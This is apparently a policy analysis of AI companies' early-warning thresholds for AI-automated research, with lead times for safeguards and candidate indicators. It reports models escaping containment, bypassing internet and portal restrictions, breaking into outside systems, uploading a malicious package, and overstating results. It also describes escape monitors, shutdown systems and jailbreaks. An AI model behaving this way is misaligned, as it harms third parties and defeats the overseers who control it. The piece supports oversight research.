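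The other baseline raises a similar problem. METR noted that Anthropic's progress had been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If causes other than AI sped up progress in late 2025, the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI may be higher than the average METR used. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the same policy and METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. People who accept all of METR's figures can still reasonably disagree about whether it had.

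In informal Slack polls, staff reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their work about 12-fold. Cotra points out that this is close to her estimate of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra's range is wide.

According to Bot Mutiny's account of the study, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The replacement route was therefore still some way off, and if Anthropic had relied on it alone, it would have had no reason to raise an alarm in 2026. METR had been right to object in May that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

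Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant to the policy's requirement that a continuing trend should bring even faster progress, but readers can't check the analysis because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic kept back

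Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This is a serious argument for a company that worries about a race, but it also gives the company more reason to hide evidence of automated research as that evidence gets stronger.

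Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published figures do. He may be right, since METR's conclusions rest on both. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might not have settled when Anthropic crossed the threshold.

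The study's independence had limits too. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill is in a weak position to insist on an early warning, though none of this suggests that METR's estimate is wrong.

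### Three filings in fifteen days

While METR was finishing its study, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, is a draft prospectus that describes the company and its risks. Companies often amend such drafts, and Zinner compares three successive versions of one paragraph:

| Date of filing | Recognising an acceleration | The threshold |
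|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic may not identify one "until after it has occurred" | Not yet declared met |
| 2 November | Anthropic had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 10 November | The admission remains | Anthropic has met it |

The change on 2 November replaced a warning about a possible failure with an admission that it had already happened. A prospectus often lists dangers that the company doesn't expect to occur, so the admission is much more significant than the warning.

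On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. It also removed its statement that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes tests of the new model, was dated the day before. In it, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the card covers one model while the filing covers the direction of the whole company.

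Anthropic made sensible use of the policy's wording when it declared the threshold met based on what it expects from future models, because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". But the filing doesn't identify those models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Without those details, outsiders can't later judge with much confidence whether the forecast was correct or a false alarm.

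Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. For this stage, its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". It also plans to check systematically whether its models pursue the aims it intended. The same filing warned that the company might lose track of some of its own processes as Claude speeds up the work, so the monitoring would ideally be in place before that happens.

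### A delay of up to 118 days, or more

If Anthropic crossed the threshold on 15 July, its declaration on 10 November came 118 days later. If it crossed earlier, the delay was longer. If it hadn't crossed by 15 July, as most of the researchers thought, the delay was shorter, and there may have been none, because a forecast can come before the doubling it predicts.

Infrequent testing explains little of the possible delay. The August report came out after 30 days, and its private version already put the acceleration just below two. METR published its studies 83 days later, and Anthropic made its declaration five days after that. For most of this time, Anthropic had an estimate close to the threshold and was trying to work out what it meant.

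Later figures didn't make it any clearer when the threshold was crossed. The estimates below use different methods and baselines, so they don't form a single trend.

| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, late September | At least 1.5 |
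| A later system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's estimate from the capabilities index, November | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 |

None of these figures had risen clearly above two when Anthropic declared the threshold met.

At twice the old pace, 118 days bring as much progress as 236 days (nearly eight months) did before. In Anthropic's example of doubled growth, effective compute would grow about fourfold in 118 days. At that pace, 118 days is about four-fifths of the time it would take to use up the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

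METR and Anthropic both thought the catastrophic risk was low in July, so on their view a delay of this length did little harm. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and attributed the difficulty to measurement: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." METR objected mainly to the public report, which made the company look further from the threshold than its private figures did.

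Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and a four-month delay would then use up a third of the time left. A shortage of computing power or good ideas could prevent this. Still, her argument is a good reason not to assume that the next delay will be harmless because one in 2026 was.

Brinsa is more concerned about disclosure. If a model helps build its successor, outsiders can influence the process only in the time between one advance inside the company and the next one it makes possible. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full evidence and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Obtaining the evidence could help officials judge the danger, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic learn any sooner whether it had crossed the threshold, since the company already had that evidence.

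### Would OpenAI's or Google's threshold have been earlier?

Anthropic probably would not have met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The threshold's lagging indicator requires progress at five times the pace of 2024, far more than a doubling. Its leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, and METR found that AI at Anthropic wasn't yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important work.

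On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level in any category, including self-improvement. The High threshold for self-improvement, which compares AI to a capable engineering assistant for every researcher, would be much easier to meet. OpenAI's growing use of AI for coding shows how quickly the company is handing over work, but can't tell us how much faster its research is going.

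Google's lower critical level for AI research is a substantial acceleration beyond historical rates. This is closer to Anthropic's criterion based on the pace of progress, and a doubling might well meet it. Google DeepMind would then face the same problem of choosing a baseline and separating AI's contribution from other factors, but without a fixed number to measure against. Its alert threshold is meant to give earlier warning, but that works only if Google can tell from tests that a model is nearing the critical level, and Anthropic's best tests had saturated before the question became pressing.

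### The release pause

On 30 November, 20 days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. In September, Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down.

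Pausing general releases can prevent outsiders from misusing a new model while Anthropic works on its safeguards. But a pause doesn't by itself stop the company from using the model for research, which is the source of the acceleration. To slow that acceleration, Anthropic would also have to limit how it uses its models internally or delay training their successors.

The pause may also make the acceleration harder for outsiders to see. Independent evaluators mostly learn about a company's progress by testing the models it releases. If Anthropic keeps its best models inside the company, outsiders will depend even more on the data it agrees to share.

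## How early does the alarm have to sound?

How much a 118-day delay matters depends on what a company has to do once it knows. Stopping a model can take less than a minute, while building a new safeguard can take most of a year. Nobody knows how long it would take to secure a model against state hackers, so an alarm that leaves plenty of time to stop a model may still come far too late to secure it.

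### Stopping a model within the hour

The fastest safeguards act without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, an automatic detector that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This safeguard needs no warning time, but it works only for behaviour the classifier recognises.

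OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. Control Room halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. If it breaks down, the output also stops, so a fault causes a needless halt instead of leaving a model unsupervised.

Those 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to stop a model. OpenAI's targets allow 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to review it, so a model could keep going for about an hour even if everyone met both targets.

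TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model got round its internet restrictions, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Nearly all the delay came after the alert. A halt 35 seconds after the acknowledgement would have ended the run less than 19 minutes after the model got round its restrictions.

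### Pauses of days and weeks

Restarting safely takes longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, but had to examine each type of work separately. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave engineers time to strengthen the research environments and extend the monitoring. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for better isolation, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

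The September incident led to a second pause, which covered training, evaluations and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. By OpenAI's account, it lasted until 1 October, 11 days after the incident. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access. OpenAI also stopped training the model involved for good and planned a new run.

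These pauses show that a large developer can stop important work at short notice. But two weeks is enough only for repairs that engineers already know how to make. The pauses were also late warnings, since a breach triggered the second and helped trigger the first. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

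### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

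The harm was small, but the delay is worrying because a more damaging action could have gone unnoticed for just as long. TechSpot reports another such delay, in which an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal in June and the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records.

The law sets much shorter deadlines for serious cases. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours. The false tip probably wouldn't count as a critical incident under either law. Both deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so they can speed up reporting but not detection.

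OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, so under a 15-day rule a company could finish repairs and restart training before it had to tell officials why it had stopped. A 72-hour rule would require the company to tell them while training was still paused. OpenAI announced its pause within a week, but another company might not.

Whether a company must report to the government also depends on legal definitions, which may differ from the company's own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal limits for computing power. A model could therefore set off the company's alarm without triggering a duty to report.

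### Seven months for new safeguards

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the best-documented case of a company building safeguards for a capability threshold. Its protections are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights.

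Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 on 15 October 2024, when its teams were already working on the safeguards against misuse. It put the protections into use seven months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, so the work took more than seven months.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built classifiers to screen requests and answers. Anthropic wrote rules about which uses to allow, generated examples of allowed and prohibited uses, trained the classifiers and had people attack them. It also set up slower monitoring and paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Even with these measures in place, Anthropic expected to need days to weeks to strengthen the classifiers against each new jailbreak.

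The security half has more than 100 controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit gives the security team a chance to notice a theft before it is complete. At ten megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a terabyte.

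ASL-3 wasn't designed to keep out state hackers. RAND, a US research institute, defines Security Level 4 (SL4) as protection against most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, which are mainly state agencies. RAND concluded in 2024 that securing model weights against the most capable attackers would require much more investment over several years. Theft matters for autonomy because a state that stole a model could run it without the developer being able to monitor or stop it.

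Progress towards that standard is hard to date. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had exempted only those working for a state. In April 2026, almost a year later, Anthropic reported that it had launched the "moonshot" projects in its safety roadmap, which research unconventional ways to reach much higher security. The launch met Anthropic's target, but we can infer little from the start of research about when the protection will exist.

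### How likely does the danger have to be?

Where to set the alarm depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If the company acts and the model is harmless, it pays C_false, the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing and the model is dangerous, it pays C_miss. Assuming the safeguards work, the expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) × C_false

doing nothing: p × C_miss

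Acting costs less when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which gives

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a dangerous system is 50 times as bad as pausing needlessly, the alarm should sound when the probability of danger reaches 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. That threshold rises to about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad, and falls to about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad.

Safeguards that only partly work raise the probability of danger above which acting is worthwhile. If they prevent half the harm, that probability is 1 ÷ 26, or about 4%. If they arrive too late to prevent any harm, they are not worth using at any probability. A company therefore needs to know its response time before it can choose its alarm level.

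The safeguards should be in place by the time the probability reaches the level given by the rule, so work on them has to start earlier. Suppose the chance that a company's best model is dangerous doubles every three months, and the company wants protection in place at 2%:

| Response time | Chance of danger when work has to start |
|---|---|
| One hour | 2% |
| Two weeks | 1.8% |
| Seven months | 0.4% |
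| Two years | 0.008% |

The doubling time is invented, but any rising risk has the same effect. No existing test of a model's abilities can distinguish a 0.4% chance of danger from no chance at all. A company that needs seven months or more to build a safeguard will therefore have to start on a forecast or a set date, before any test result justifies it. Starting early is easier to justify than the table suggests, because the first months of building a safeguard usually cost much less than a pause.

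### The price of frequent alarms

If a company sounds the alarm whenever the chance of danger reaches 2%, alarms at exactly that level will be false 49 times out of 50. The formula includes the direct losses from those false alarms, but not their effect on how staff respond to later ones. If staff grow tired of false alarms and act on only half of all alarms, the company gets half the protection, as it would if its safeguards worked half the time. A company can reduce this effect by starting with a small response, such as having a person look more closely, and pausing only on stronger evidence.

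Outsiders may lose patience too. A government might ignore a warning after several earlier ones came to nothing, and customers might go elsewhere after several pauses. But silence also reduces trust, as Anthropic found when the Philadelphia police responded to its late notice by publicly telling technology companies to prevent false tips.

Competitors can make each alarm more expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI would absorb the cost of its monitoring instead of passing it on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause.

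Anthropic may have been right that it didn't need to pause, but it was in a poor position to be sure. Haiku 4.5 had sent the false tip a month earlier, and the police did not hear of it until October. A company that is slow to detect misbehaviour will have fewer reasons to pause than one that looks harder, and it may gain a short-term advantage over the more careful company.

Companies could remove that advantage by slowing down together, but this carries legal risk. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing Amodei's call to slow development.

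People who favour frequent alarms reply that a catastrophe, unlike a needless pause, can't be reversed. This is a good reason to set C_miss very high. Thousands of deaths are far worse than a few weeks of lost research, and 50 to one may be far too low a ratio. But if we set C_miss to infinity, the alarm level falls to zero and the alarm never stops. That may be a reasonable argument for not building such models at all, but it doesn't help us decide when to act.

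A pause may also add to the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose it raises the chance that a careless rival causes the same catastrophe by one percentage point. The company should then pause only if its own model has more than a 1% chance of causing it, however terrible the catastrophe would be, because it would be equally bad whoever caused it. This objection applies to pauses that let a rival take the lead, but much less to monitoring or better security, which barely change who is ahead. A company can therefore set a much lower alarm threshold for those measures.

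### The precaution taken for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 shows how this can work. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic judged that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need ASL-3 protections. But the model had improved on some related tasks, and Anthropic expected its successors to come near the threshold soon. It decided to apply those protections to its next frontier model whether or not tests had shown a need for them.

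Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including ones about obtaining viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic still couldn't say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and explained that "it takes longer to determine their status" as models get closer. Testing is therefore likely to take longest when a company most needs a quick result.

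If Anthropic had waited for a firm answer before starting work on the protections, it would still have been waiting in May 2025. If it had started then and needed another seven months, the protections would have been ready in December at the earliest, and Anthropic would have had to delay the release or let people use the model without them. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude 4 You* that because Anthropic might need ASL-3 soon, "they need it now".

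The cost rule supports the decision. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but only on a narrow range of topics. Anthropic also left the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections, and it could remove ASL-3 from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model didn't need it. If helping someone make a biological weapon is 1,000 times as bad as these drawbacks, which seems conservative, a 0.1% chance of it is enough to justify acting. Since Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, the chance was surely higher than that.

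The approach can confuse outsiders. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* didn't understand how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had, and wondered whether Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment without technically breaking it. Also, if a company never determines whether a model crossed the threshold, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false, and the company can't learn whether it set the threshold well.

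A company would also find it harder to take the same precaution against dangerous autonomy. Filtering questions about weapons affects few customers, but limiting what a model may do inside the company slows the research it most wants to speed up. A false alarm therefore does more harm, so a company that follows the rule will wait for stronger evidence unless it thinks missing a real danger would also be correspondingly worse. It can avoid some of that wait by building and testing the limits in advance, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, so that it only has to decide whether to switch them on.

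The table lists the main safeguards and the warning time each one needs. These times are only a rough guide because they come from a few cases at two companies. Most also leave out the time it takes for somebody to notice the problem.

| Safeguard | Warning time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Block a suspicious action | None, if the classifier recognises it | Anthropic's real-time classifier |
| Stop one job | 35 seconds from the decision; about an hour with detection and review | OpenAI's targets; nearly three hours in September 2026 |
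| Alert officials to a serious incident | 72 hours in New York; 15 days in California | Legal deadlines; the police waited 81 days to hear of the false tip |
| Strengthen classifiers against a new jailbreak | Days to weeks | Anthropic's aim |
| Pause training and repair known weaknesses | About two weeks, and longer for some work | OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 |
| Build protections against misuse and non-state theft | At least seven months | ASL-3, October 2024 to May 2025 |
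| Secure weights against state hackers | Probably several years | RAND's assessment; Anthropic was still launching research projects in 2026 |
| Invent a safeguard against loss of control | Unknown | Most companies list only open research directions |

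## Which indicators would give real lead time?

A company that needs seven months to build a safeguard can't wait for a test to show danger, so it has to watch some other measure. For each candidate, it has to know what the measure comes before, how long before, how often it has been wrong, and who can see it.

Nobody has measured how much warning any indicator gives of dangerous autonomy, because that danger hasn't fully arrived. The best substitute is to measure how much warning an indicator gives of a smaller event, such as Anthropic's declaration on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research.

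### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers score the predictions. They look up the probability p that the model gave to each correct token, then average the negative logarithms:

loss = average of −ln p

A lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record and proposed loss as a measure developers could share. OpenAI tests each model on code it kept out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the middle column converts each loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability.

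| Loss | Probability given to the correct token | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

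The fast stretch may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the average over the whole record is a better guide than the latest slope. The choice makes a large difference to a company that sets its alarm at 0.76 and fears what happens at 0.70:

| Assumed pace | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
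|---|---|
| The pace before February 2026 | 2.7 years |
| The average since GPT-3.5 | About a year |
| Four times the old pace | 8 months |
| Seven times | 4.6 months |
| Ten times | 3.3 months |

Seven months of work on safeguards would fit into the first three rows but not the last two.

It is also unclear which abilities will follow a given loss. OpenAI did not know that a model with a loss of 0.76 could produce new mathematics until one did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess, and it does not specifically mention autonomy.

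Loss has already failed to reflect one big change in capability. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. During those years OpenAI introduced reasoning models, whose gains come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic's best models had been taking more than a year to gain that many points.

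In 2026 the measures disagreed in the other direction. Loss fell sharply, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in two capability indices, its own and Epoch AI's. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that using it well raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. If so, the drop in loss could be a false alarm about overall ability, or an early sign of gains that later training hasn't yet brought out.

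Some of the drop might not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This makes it less likely that the curve's shape is purely an artefact.

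Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so the warning should last at least as long as that later training, probably weeks or months. However, each company uses its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company isn't comparable to the same loss at another.

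### Research done by AI inside companies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the acceleration of AI research by AI as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They think companies are best placed to track it. The simplest measure is how much code people merge into the company's shared software.

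Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, since researchers also have to choose questions and interpret results. A standard economic assumption is that

research output ∝ code^a × other work^(1−a)

where a is coding's share of the job. If the other work stays the same, output grows as follows:

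| Coding's share of the job | Eight times as much useful code | Half of that is padding |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| A third | 2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Half | 2.8-fold | 2-fold |

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several models of this general kind and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree, and their doubts are reasonable because software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed one popular test.

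Kwa published this on 8 July, 125 days before Anthropic declared its threshold met. That is one of the few measurable lead times in this field. But if Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, the lead over the actual crossing was at most a week. Anthropic had the daily figures, so it could have seen the trend earlier.

Surveys of staff give much earlier warning. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR also found early signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

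Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. In a company survey of Claude Opus 4.6 users, the median reported productivity gain was 100%, and answers ranged from 30% to 700%. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%.

Both could be roughly right, because the total also depends on computing power, meetings and waiting for experiments. The question is also vague. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what Anthropic meant when it reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Taken literally, it means that AI helps the company as much as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour without AI. Someone who finishes one coding task four times as fast might give the same answer, even though the gain to the company would be much smaller.

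An alarm set at a reported doubling would have gone off at least eight months before Anthropic's declaration. Much of that lead came from exaggeration. But if a company asks the same people the same question every month, and they exaggerate consistently, the change in their answers may be informative even when the level isn't. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold gain, so the answers had at least moved in the right direction.

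Benchmark trends can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, well before coding agents could have done much research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, argues that this acceleration was mainly OpenAI's and came from reasoning models, and that Anthropic's similar acceleration in late 2025 could have come from the same technique, adopted later. On that view, two companies each sped up once, which only looks like AI automating research.

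In a partial reply, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, and hiring and experiments didn't speed up either, then each unit of research must be producing more progress than people thought. That would make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely once AI does take over the research. The trend is therefore worth watching whichever explanation is right, though the dates a company should prepare for would depend on the explanation.

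Outsiders have looked for public indicators that could substitute for monitoring inside companies. METR's *Notes* describe attempts to count discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and to separate human from AI contributions in a public contest to train a small model quickly. Sarma and colleagues expect inferences from such indirect signals to be far less reliable than internal monitoring.

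### Tests of research judgement

To replace researchers, AI has to be good at deciding what to try. Two tests published in October 2026 gave opposite impressions of how close it is to that.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used the computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models would have matched the best human attempts three to four months before Opus 5.5.

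Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups claimed more than the results supported.

TasteVal and Epoch's test measure different parts of research. TasteVal gives a model a question and rewards it for using few resources to reach the answer. Epoch's test requires the model to come up with the idea, and a model that searches efficiently can still pursue the wrong one.

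The two tests also use different human standards. TasteVal's experts worked on the problems they were given, whereas Epoch compared models with a method already known to have worked. If a hundred teams look for a better method and one finds it, a model as good as the typical team will fail 99 times out of 100. A model could therefore score low on Epoch's test and still be able to do much of an ordinary researcher's job.

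Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but Epoch's test can't show how much. Two newer models came closer to a full solution, but they already knew of the human method. A test like this stops being useful once its answer gets into the training data, so an evaluator needs a steady supply of unpublished discoveries, which companies have and outsiders mostly lack.

METR's November tests agreed more with Epoch's. Besides the evaluations that no METR researcher found useful, Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues ran these tests alongside the time horizon measurements, which showed the same generation of models improving fast.

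A company could use a test like TasteVal as an early warning and a test like Epoch's as a later one. A model that passes the first can already make human researchers more productive. By the time a model regularly passes the second, it is doing the work that the thresholds for automated research are meant to warn about. The time between the two is unknown, and TasteVal's trend covers less than a year.

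### Near misses

Airlines study near misses because they happen much more often than crashes and so provide data sooner. AI companies now have near misses to study too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

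Four cases are too few to show a trend. Even if the next six weeks had brought eight, a rise at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five with no change in the models or the tests.

A count of intrusions also means little without the number of opportunities. Four intrusions in 1,000 test runs is a higher rate than eight in 4,000. The count also depends on precautions and disclosure. OpenAI barred internet access from its frontier training in October, which should reduce intrusions regardless of its models' tendencies. In November, dprkay drew attention to a brief OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own research infrastructure on 19 July, during another security test.

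The frequency of near misses therefore predicts very little so far, but their details are more useful. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Even one confirmed case of a model hiding an intrusion would be a serious warning. Such cases would also be the hardest to find, so a long period without finding one is weak reassurance.

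### Expert forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

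The group's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and has AI take over AI research during 2027. It was one possible story rather than the authors' average forecast, but so far it has been more accurate than their more cautious dates. Mowshowitz notes that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

Other experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In February, according to METR, Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. A large survey of AI researchers put the median date for machines that outperform people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey did.

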